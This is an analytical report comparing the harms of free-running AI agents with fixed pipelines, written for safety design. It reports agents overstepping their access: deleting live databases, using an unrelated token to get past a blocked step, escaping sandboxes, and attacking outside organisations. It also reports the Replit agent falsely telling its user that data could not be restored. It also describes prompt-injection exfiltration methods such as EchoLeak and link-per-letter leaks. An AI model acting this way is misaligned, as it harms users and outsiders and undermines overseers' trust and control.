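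The pipeline also makes errors when no one is attacking it. At the 1% misreading rate used earlier, it sends 100 wrong payments a month. If they average £1,000 and the recipients return 97% of the money, the remaining loss is £3,000 a month, more than the loss from attacks. Attacks are far rarer, but each one costs more because the attacker chooses the amount and does not intend to return it.

Attack probabilities are also hard to estimate, because attackers respond to success. If word spread that the pipeline pays false invoices, ten times as many might arrive, and the monthly loss to attacks would rise to £22,400.

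However, the 20% success rate may be much too high for hidden instructions aimed at recent models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test of 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, where a classifier checks each action before it runs. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a comparable automatic review, was 5.83%. At that rate, the pipeline's loss would fall to about £650. But the testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and attackers who adapt to a particular system may do better. A false account number on an ordinary-looking invoice is also a different problem, because it contains no instruction to detect.

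### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users never to combine three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. If a system has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the model fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft.

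Willison thinks the outgoing channel is usually the easiest to remove, but it can be hard to recognise. Loading an image or opening a web address can send information to whoever runs the site. Willison describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude chatbot, since fixed, in which a web page got the model to spell out its user's name by following one link for each letter. Although the model only read pages, whoever ran the site could work out the name from the pages it opened.

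Waghmare and Sufi's study suggests that a rule can miss many attacks if it treats reading as harmless. They replayed records of agent tests, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A rule requiring approval for actions that change something would have paused 18 of the 29. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks, once the agent had read any data, would have paused all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, this broader rule would have raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. All the records came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers did not rerun the agents to see what they would have done after a pause.

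The trifecta covers only data theft, so it doesn't flag the invoice pipeline. The model there sees one email at a time and has no private data to leak, but an outsider can still take the company's money.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

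- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to check them. Meta illustrates the options with an email assistant.

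| Properties kept | What the developer restricts | Effect on the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Changing state and external communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft |
| A and C | Sensitive systems and private data | It runs in a test environment with no real data |
| B and C | Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends |

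The rule is adapted from an older one from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Chromium's 2019 guideline, programmers should combine no more than two of these three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

Meta's rule reverses the ladder's ranking of the two invented systems. The invoice pipeline reads email from strangers, has access to a bank account and sends payments, so it has all three properties and needs supervision. The coding agent may read an untrusted bug report and can change files, but it has no access to anything sensitive, so it can run without supervision. Neither Meta's rule nor the trifecta has a condition about who picks the next step.

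In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as stolen data. But he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can freely write to and communicate with any system except those that matter to its user's security. His example was an agent in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

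Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection for the user, but it makes the rule depend heavily on deciding which systems matter. It also does not address harm to other people. One of Meta's examples of a system with properties A and C is a research assistant that fills in web forms and sends requests to any address. An attacker could use such an assistant to send spam without affecting anything its user cares about. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule does not cover.

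### What human approval adds

In the formula, human approval lowers the chance that a harmful action goes ahead, by an amount that depends on how often the person notices the problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the company also tested how people respond to a dangerous one.

In that study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at some point one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

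If a reviewer caught 13.6% of the pipeline's malicious invoices, the expected loss to attacks would fall only from £2,240 to about £1,935. The study may understate what careful reviewers can do, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic alternative. A finance clerk with a list of suppliers' known accounts might do much better, but one who sees only the name and amount the model extracted has little to check them against.

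People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests the pipeline's operator would do better to ask for approval only when a supplier's account details are new or have changed, rather than 10,000 times a month.

### Honest errors

The trifecta and the Rule of Two are defences against attackers, so an agent can satisfy either and still do serious damage by mistake. Meta gives the example of an internal coding agent that can change live production systems with little human intervention. It satisfies the Rule of Two because its developers filter out data from untrusted authors. The invented coding agent with live credentials would also satisfy the rule if all its bug reports and code came from trusted staff. Its expected harm of £25,090 a month comes entirely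 from mistakes. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the threats that need other protection.

Willison also treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems, and worries more about injection. He recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief can do little with them. The limits also reduce accidental damage, because an agent that misuses a credential by mistake can't spend past them.

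## How do fixed pipelines cause harm?

A spending limit works on a fixed program as well as on an agent, and some fixed programs have badly needed one. Two government systems, one in Australia and one in the US state of Michigan, followed written rules and used no language model. Together they imposed unlawful debts on more than 450,000 people or falsely accused them of fraud. In Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, a model answered questions using documents that a program had fetched. At the software company Cline, an automated job for sorting bug reports ran a free agent inside its one fixed step. These four cases show how much a system can damage or expose when its developers have decided most or all of its steps in advance. They are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often fixed pipelines fail compared with agents.

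### Debts raised by rule

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It was purely rule-based. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judge describes these steps:

1. The program took a person's income from tax office records and divided it evenly over the fortnights of a set period.
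2. It compared each fortnight's share with the income the person had reported for that fortnight.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference.
4. If the person didn't explain it, the scheme recorded a debt, which the government collected from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

Officials at the Department of Human Services designed the process, and the cabinet approved it. Nobody attacked the system, and its outside input consisted of tax records and what people typed into an online form.

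The fault was in the first step. Someone might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and then correctly report no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Spread over all 26 fortnights, that pay is A$500 a fortnight. The comparison would then show A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, although the person declared everything. Australian law bases the benefit on what people actually earn in each fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

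The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money. When officials recalculated certain debts from other evidence, the new figure was at least the amount already collected. But the government had no legal basis for demanding any debt it had calculated by averaging alone.

The Australian government promised to refund the money it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement and agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more in a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. Other harm could not be undone. The 2026 judgment refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, and the second settlement covers people who became mentally ill after such a death.

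The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for fraud in unemployment claims. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", branching rules that the state's unemployment agency wrote and a contractor coded. When the program found a discrepancy between an employer's records and a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer arrived within 10 or 14 days, it recorded deliberate fraud. It also recorded deliberate fraud for certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant said that any false information was unintentional. It then issued notices and demands, and the state took money from claimants' tax refunds and wages.

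MiDAS also used an "income-spreading" formula, which averaged a claimant's income over a quarter and assigned the average to each week, according to an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. The agency's notice to one claimant, Khadija Cole, listed wages of exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. Another claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account about ten months after her benefits ended. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

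From 2013 to 2015, MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, according to Michigan Public (2022). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state has acknowledged that 93% of the findings no human reviewed were wrong. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and under a later settlement it suspended collection and reviewed the findings. Michigan then passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

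The state repaid the money it had taken but resisted paying further damages. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). By then the people affected had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Three of the five plaintiffs in the federal case had filed for bankruptcy and owed debts that included the agency's claims, although two of those three also signed judgments admitting fraud.

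Robodebt and MiDAS fall below the lowest level of Hugging Face's scale, which ranks systems by what a language model's output controls. Neither used a language model, so they aren't evidence of how a pipeline containing one behaves. But neither had any control-flow autonomy, and that did not limit the harm they caused.

### One answer at a time

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's own documents. In the basic design, a program follows steps that Microsoft chose. It fetches emails and files related to the user's question, adds them to the model's input, and displays the model's answer. According to Rankiteo's *Aim Security*, Copilot could read whatever the user could, including Outlook email, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats.

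In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported a flaw in this design, which they named EchoLeak. Anyone could send the user an email, and the program could place that email in the model's input alongside private documents. The displayed answer could also carry information out of the company. An outsider could therefore extract private data from the model's input without the victim clicking on anything. Willison (2025) counted it as another case of the lethal trifecta. Microsoft had installed defences, including a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, but Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the exploit got past several of them.

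EchoLeak was a demonstrated flaw, but it is not known to have harmed anyone. Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft's notice describes a flaw that "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), which quotes the notice, gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use and no need for customers to act. The default settings had left users exposed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, and a patch could not have recovered any emails already stolen, but Microsoft stated that no attacker had reached users' data.

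Copilot's place on the ladder is debatable. A program that fetches documents once and displays one answer is a simple processor. An assistant that writes its own search queries is closer to the tool-call rung, and one that can decide to search again is a multi-step agent. Windows Central calls Copilot an agent. However, the flaw exposed data already in the model's input, so an attacker did not need the model to take extra steps.

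### An agent inside a fixed job

Cline makes a coding agent and publishes its code on GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. On 21 December 2025, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company added an automated job to sort these issues. Each new issue started the job, in which Anthropic's model Claude read and analysed the issue and could run commands on the temporary machine where the job ran.

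The job could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change any code. However, it shared a cache, a store of saved files that later jobs reuse, with the nightly job that released new versions of Cline's software. The release job held the credentials for publishing those versions, and someone who hijacked Claude through the text of an issue could use the shared cache to reach those credentials.

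Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until he published it on 9 February, and then removed the job within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers download its command-line tool, so the exposed token kept working. On 17 February an unknown person used that token to publish a version of the tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source program. About eight hours later, Cline released a clean version and revoked the token.

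Unlike EchoLeak, this flaw led to actual harm, though slight. Everyone who installed that version got a program they had not asked for, but it contained no malicious code and they could uninstall it. The intruder could have used the same token to publish something far worse. Cline doesn't say how many people were affected. It presents the issue-sorting job as the source of the exposed token but doesn't say when anyone stole it, and the AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* says only that the intruder "reportedly" used this route.

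Cline's job looked like the lowest rung from outside because it had one trigger and one task, but it ran a free agent that could execute code, which puts it near the top. The case partly supports the ladder, since a malicious issue could only have produced a wrong label if the model had been limited to choosing one from a list. But the model's freedom did not give it the publishing credentials. Without the shared cache, the same agent would have been working on a temporary machine with little access to anything valuable. Cline addressed both the agent's freedom and the shared cache. It removed the job, limited any future automation of this kind to reading, and stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials.

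### Why the damage grew

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared tax records with reported income, and its officers used the results to pick about 20,000 files a year for manual review. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016 the automated version sent out 20,000 notices a week, roughly 52 times as many. This increase matters because the number of runs multiplies every other term in the expected-harm formula. The figures come from the overview by the royal commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

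Automation also made it easy to reopen old cases. Robodebt went back about five years, and MiDAS reviewed claims from as early as 2007. By then, people had moved house, employers had closed, and payslips had disappeared. At the start of Robodebt, the department was telling people on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

A fixed pipeline needs a rule for missing information, and both governments chose one that went against the person. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that the automated system would raise most debts without a reply. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed. A caseworker who got no answer could have called the employer. An agent with access to a phone or email might have done the same, though it could also have misunderstood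 the reply.

The systems kept their powers between cases. MiDAS could send demands without the state of Michigan authorising each one, and Copilot could read a user's files whether or not the question needed them. Cline's npm token had no short expiry date, so it still worked eight days after the company believed it had been revoked.

Nobody checked each case, and this was partly deliberate. The Michigan agency wanted its software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Michigan later acknowledged that it had failed to make sure a person double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). In Australia, officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the first letters so that people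 would have to respond online.

A human check alone would not have been enough. Michigan staff made some of the fraud findings, but they applied the same logic trees as the program. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan therefore gave little weight to the contractors' argument that people had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases, since a claimant who did not reply was guilty under the rules either way. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each recommended decision, but an examiner who rejected the computer's recommendation would have needed a manager's approval, so accepting it would have been easier. Staff were also reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, and the firm wanted to change that culture, though the reluctance may have been one of the agency's better safeguards.

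Some of these systems were also trusted more than they deserved because they were predictable, though this is harder to prove. After many complaints, the Australian government paused Robodebt in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, examined it. He read its business rules and concluded in April that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". The scheme resumed, and ministers cited his report as proof that it was lawful. Because the rules were written down, he had something definite to approve, which he would not have had with a free agent. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled his investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. Pressure to find budget savings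 probably did more to keep the scheme going than any trust in fixed rules.

### Are the faults easier to find and repair?

Defenders of fixed pipelines can argue that people can find, test for and repair their failures. The two rule-based systems support much of this. Testing Robodebt on a person who had worked for half the year would have exposed the problem with its averaging, and one questionnaire from a claimant who had made an innocent mistake would have exposed the problem with MiDAS. Because a rule gives the same result each time, one test result is evidence about every similar case, whereas a successful test of an agent is weaker evidence about its next run.

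A fixed rule also makes it easier to find the people it harmed. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could look for every debt that used averaging. Michigan could review the fraud findings from the period when the automatic process was on. If an agent had judged 433,000 people individually, for slightly different reasons each time, somebody might have had to reconsider every case separately. Even so, the search was expensive. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes a huge government programme to identify the debts and refund the money.

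But being easy to find did not mean that a fault was quickly repaired.

| System | Documented warning | What the operator did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers' advice, late 2014 | Stopped raising debts from averaging alone, November 2019 | About five years |
| MiDAS | State auditor's report, June 2015 | Switched off automatic fraud findings, August 2015 | Two months, after about 20 months of operation |
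| Copilot | Aim's report, January 2025 | Finished the fix, May 2025 | About four months |
| Cline's issue-sorting job | Khan's report, 1 January 2026 | Removed the job, 9 February 2026 | 39 days |

Before Robodebt began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not fit the law. Welfare groups and members of the tribunal that heard appeals later gave warnings too. When the tribunal cancelled a debt because averaging could not prove it, the Department of Human Services dealt with that person's case but kept using averaging for everyone else. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Neither department acted on the advice or had it finalised.

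Officials could also have tested the system more, but they launched the full online version without properly evaluating the pilot or trying out its screens on users. The royal commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called the system "extremely rigid" and said it would stay in place until people changed its rules. This rigidity makes faults easier to diagnose, but a known fault will keep recurring at full scale until the operator acts.

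The defense of fixed pipelines is weaker when they contain a model. Microsoft knew all of Copilot's basic steps, which were simple, but the flaw depended on what a stranger might write in an email. No test can cover every possible email, and Microsoft's own filters missed the attack. Cline removed its faulty steps in half an hour, but revoking the permissions was harder because the company's management page showed no active tokens while one still worked.

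The defender is right that faults in rule-based systems are easier to diagnose and trace afterwards, and this is a good reason to prefer fixed rules when they can do the job. But an operator still has to act on what people find. The faster a pipeline runs and the more authority it has, the more harm each week of delay causes. A daily limit on new debts would have reduced that harm without anyone having to understand the fault.

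The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body with the power to audit these systems. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. BTW Media reported that in March 2026 the government still listed important parts of the work on automated decisions as unfinished.

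## How far does a sandbox limit what a free-running agent can do?

The pipelines in Australia and Michigan did so much damage because they could reach people's benefits, tax refunds and wages. By contrast, the estimate of £100 a month for the hypothetical coding agent assumes that its container works and that the finished patch carries nothing harmful out of it.

### The layers of a sandbox

"Sandboxed" can describe very different set-ups, because a sandbox combines several restrictions and the operator sets each one separately.

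A sandbox restricts, among other things, which files an agent can reach. A container has its own files, but the operator can also share outside folders with it. If the operator gave a coding agent write access to the company's real repository instead of a copy, the agent could delete the company's code from inside the container.

A sandbox can protect the machine it runs on and still leave the internet open. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, which by default ran an agent's code in a container that protected the host machine but didn't restrict internet access. The researchers therefore distinguish three kinds of environment. An unconstrained environment gives access to both the internet and the local machine, a protected one shields the local machine, and a constrained one also limits internet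 access, memory and computing power. An agent in a protected environment can't damage its developer's computer, but it can send the developer's data to a stranger or interfere with other people's websites.

Operators often leave the network open because agents need to download software. They can instead allow connections only to listed addresses, but if a listed site accepts uploads, an agent can send stolen data to the same site it downloads libraries from. A connection to another service may also expand what an agent can do, which is one reason Cihon and colleagues found it hard to rate environments consistently.

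Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, let an agent act on systems outside the container. If the container has a network connection and holds a token for a cloud database, the agent can delete the database with a single request. The container doesn't protect the database, because the database is on the cloud provider's servers.

An operator can also cap memory, processor time and the length of a run. These caps stop runaway programs and bills, but they do little against a harmful action that needs hardly any computing, such as one of the deletions described below, which took nine seconds.

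The last layer is the environment's lifetime. A reset removes damaged files and any injected instruction that the agent saved for a later run, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent. Storage that outlives the environment weakens this layer. Cline's issue-sorting agent ran on a temporary machine, but the danger came from a cache that the machine shared with later jobs.

### What still leaves a sealed environment

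Even if a container has no network and no credentials, the agent's result leaves it, because the operator wants to use that result. The coding agent's result is a patch. Once the operator adds it to the company's software, the new code runs on live servers and can access customers' data that the agent itself could not.

Suppose the agent's 1,000 runs a month each produce a patch, 1% of the patches contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch 90% of those. One faulty patch a month then reaches the live system. If that patch costs the company £5,000, it costs fifty times as much as the £100 a month spent on resets. Human programmers also write faulty patches, so the company would bear some of this cost without the agent. But the container doesn't reduce that cost, and it can't detect a weakness that the agent added by following instructions in a repository file.

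An agent in a sandbox can also affect the outside world through the advice it gives people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an environment "mediated" if an agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. They contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars. A person can reject a recommendation, but that helps only if they check it. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, few testers refused the dangerous command.

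Data needs the most care when another program uses it without anyone checking it first. Even if the invoice pipeline's developer ran the extraction step in a perfectly sealed container, an invoice with a false account number would do just as much harm, because the container is meant to release that number as part of its result.

### Agents with live access

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose platform builds and hosts software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but evidently nothing in the software enforced it. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and was able to.

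Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production databases, which live applications use. According to Replit's current documentation, the setting that tells a program which database to use has the same name everywhere, but it points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published application. An agent that repeated the mistake in a session would delete test data. Replit could make this change without reducing the agent's freedom to choose its steps.

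Seven months later, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He was managing the move with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file recording which ones exist. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, he explains that he put the new site in the same set-up as his course platform, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

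Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the record on the old one, so Terraform began creating systems that already existed. He stopped Terraform and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. While the agent worked, he gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current record with one that listed the live course platform. It then had Terraform destroy everything listed. That removed two and a half years of coursework and every backup Grigorev could see. Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

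Grigorev was present throughout. He had noticed the first mistake from the suspiciously long list of new systems, but he let the destroy command run because it seemed a logical way to remove what Terraform had created.

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He had given a routine task to an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, it found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent had been given written rules against destructive commands, but those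 rules had no effect on what the token could do.

Crane and Railway disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, and he restored a three-month-old copy. After he wrote his account, Railway recovered the data with the help of separate disaster backups. Both sides agree that the token had more power than its job required and that Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately. Someone who deleted it through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway has since extended that delay to requests from programs.

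| | Invented coding agent | Replit | Grigorev | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent could reach | Copied files in a container | A live database | The live systems of two projects | Everything in the hosting account |
| Separation of test and live systems | Complete | Not automatic | None, to save money | Separate environments, but one token reached both |
| Surviving copy | The original repository | A rollback the agent said wouldn't work | A copy only Amazon could see | The provider's disaster backups |
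| Recovery | Reset by the operator | By the user | By Amazon, after 24 hours | By Railway, after more than 30 hours |

All four agents could choose their own steps, so that freedom can't explain why three of them destroyed live data and the fourth can't do so. The difference is explained by their permissions and the separation of test from live systems. The losses were temporary because backups existed, though Grigorev and Crane were lucky, since neither knew there was a usable recent copy. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports a less fortunate case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and backups saved only part of the data.

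We can't tell from these cases, or from the well-known pipeline failures, how often such damage happens, and it isn't always clear that an agent was to blame. In December 2025, an Amazon cost-tracking service in one Chinese region reportedly went down for about 13 hours. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, engineers had allegedly let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

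If Amazon is right, the case supports judging a system by its permissions. But freedom also mattered at PocketOS, where a fixed script for the staging task would probably have stopped when the credential didn't match. The agent instead looked for another way to continue, as agents did in Ma and colleagues' experiment when a safety check failed. It found a token and used it to delete a live database, which the token's permissions allowed.

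### When might full autonomy be acceptable?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define full autonomy as the ability to perform all tasks without oversight or control. They argue that it isn't a desirable goal unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend.

No operator can be certain that a sandbox contains all of an agent's effects, so the other two conditions, limited abilities and good alignment, also matter. A model with limited abilities is less likely to find a gap in the sandbox, and a well-aligned one is less likely to use a gap it finds. If containment were certain, these conditions would add little, because even a badly behaved agent could harm nobody outside.

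The coding agent doesn't fully meet the first condition, since its patches leave the container. Somebody has to review them before they go live, so the system still needs oversight even though the agent works alone. The condition on capabilities is awkward because an operator will want the most capable model available to fix more bugs, but a model's skill at finding faults in a repository also helps it find faults in a container.

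### Testing the container again

A container is software and can have flaws. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security and intelligence agency, reported that OpenAI models under test had got beyond their intended environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. A container that held an older model may not hold a stronger one, so an operator who changes to a stronger model needs to test the container again, even if nothing else has changed. The agency recommends regular adversarial testing, isolating agents, and giving them only the permissions their tasks need.

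Two other reports from the same summer show that a sandbox can fail to protect people without any agent breaking out of it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had believed the test environment was sealed, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left it connected to the internet. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic didn't notice any of them until the review in July, and the two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed either.

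The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber-security exercise. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so they could download the tools they needed. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, but only because people were careful. In the most serious case, a volunteer who maintained a public software project refused to accept harmful code from an agent. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

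In both cases the sandbox protected the organisation running the tests. Anthropic's sensitive systems were out of reach, and AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from the rest of its infrastructure. The people at risk were outsiders, as they would be with AutoGen's default container. An operator that checks only whether its own machines are safe could approve all three set-ups.

A model may also become less careful when it believes its environment is sealed. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and for most of each run Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In a follow-up, Anthropic put two newer models through a simulation of one incident. They took harmful actions much less often than the original model, though still at "concerning rates", and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because that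 was true, the result may not carry over to real systems. It still supports AISI's view that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

Both organisations were testing skill at cyber-attacks with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so an agent that fixes bugs would probably do such things far less often. But any operator could make the same mistakes in a set-up, and some are easy to check for. Before each change of model or settings, the operator of the coding agent could try to reach an outside address from inside the container, search the container for credentials, and see which files survive a reset. Anthropic concludes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs as they happened would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

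### How much rests on the containment?

In the earlier invented example, attacks and misread invoices together cost the invoice pipeline £5,240 a month, which is £5,140 more than the coding agent's resets. Over 1,000 runs, the agent would cost more than the pipeline if harm outside the container averaged more than £5.14 a run. One £5,000 loss about every 970 runs would be enough, whether it came from a faulty patch or a token left in the container.

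Rarer failures can also cancel the coding agent's lead over the pipeline if they cost more. The six runs in Anthropic's review amount to about one in 23,500. If the agent caused serious harm outside its container at that rate, it would be worse than the pipeline if each case cost more than about £120,000. A break-in at another company could easily cost that much. The rate comes from models that were told to attack, so it is probably too high for an agent fixing bugs. But a mistake in the settings affects every run until somebody notices it, so several failures may come close together.

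Nearly all of the agent's advantage over the pipeline therefore depends on the containment. With live credentials and no backups, the same agent's expected harm was £25,090 a month, almost five times the pipeline's total. The containment also takes more work to maintain than the comparison shows. Anyone who reads the pipeline's three lines of code can see that it pays out money, but the agent's operator has to keep checking that the network is still off, that nobody has added a credential, and that someone is still reading the patches.

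## Does fixing the steps in advance protect a system that reads untrusted text?

The coding agent's container limits the damage after an outsider's text has misled the model. Other defences fix the system's steps before the model reads any such text. If these defences work, control flow affects risk directly, which would support the ladders.

### Planning before reading

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send the report to the address in Bob's notes." The notes are in a shared document, and an attacker has added a line asking the reader to email the payroll file to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the notes before choosing its next action, so it may follow the attacker's line and send the payroll file.

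Now suppose the model has to write its whole plan when it has seen only the user's request. The plan is to read Bob's notes, find the address and send the report. The program runs only those steps, so the attacker's line in the notes can't add a second email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to such designs, describes the principle as planning in a trusted state and then keeping the plan unchanged. The same plan would not have this protection if the model wrote it after opening the notes.

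A plan can contain branches, such as asking the user for an address if the notes don't contain one. An attacker who deletes the address from the notes can trigger that question, but can't add a branch to the plan.

More simply, the attacker can replace Bob's address with their own. Every step then runs as planned, but the report goes to the attacker. Girrens and Wang's tampered Acme invoice works the same way.

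### Four designs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. It describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees. Four of them would handle the request about Bob's notes in quite different ways.

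In the action-selector design, the model translates the user's request into one of several actions the developer has defined, and it never sees the action's result. A customer-service bot might offer a link to the last order or to the password settings. The model never reads Bob's notes, so text in them can't influence it, but it also can't find the address. The developer would have to add an action for this kind of request.

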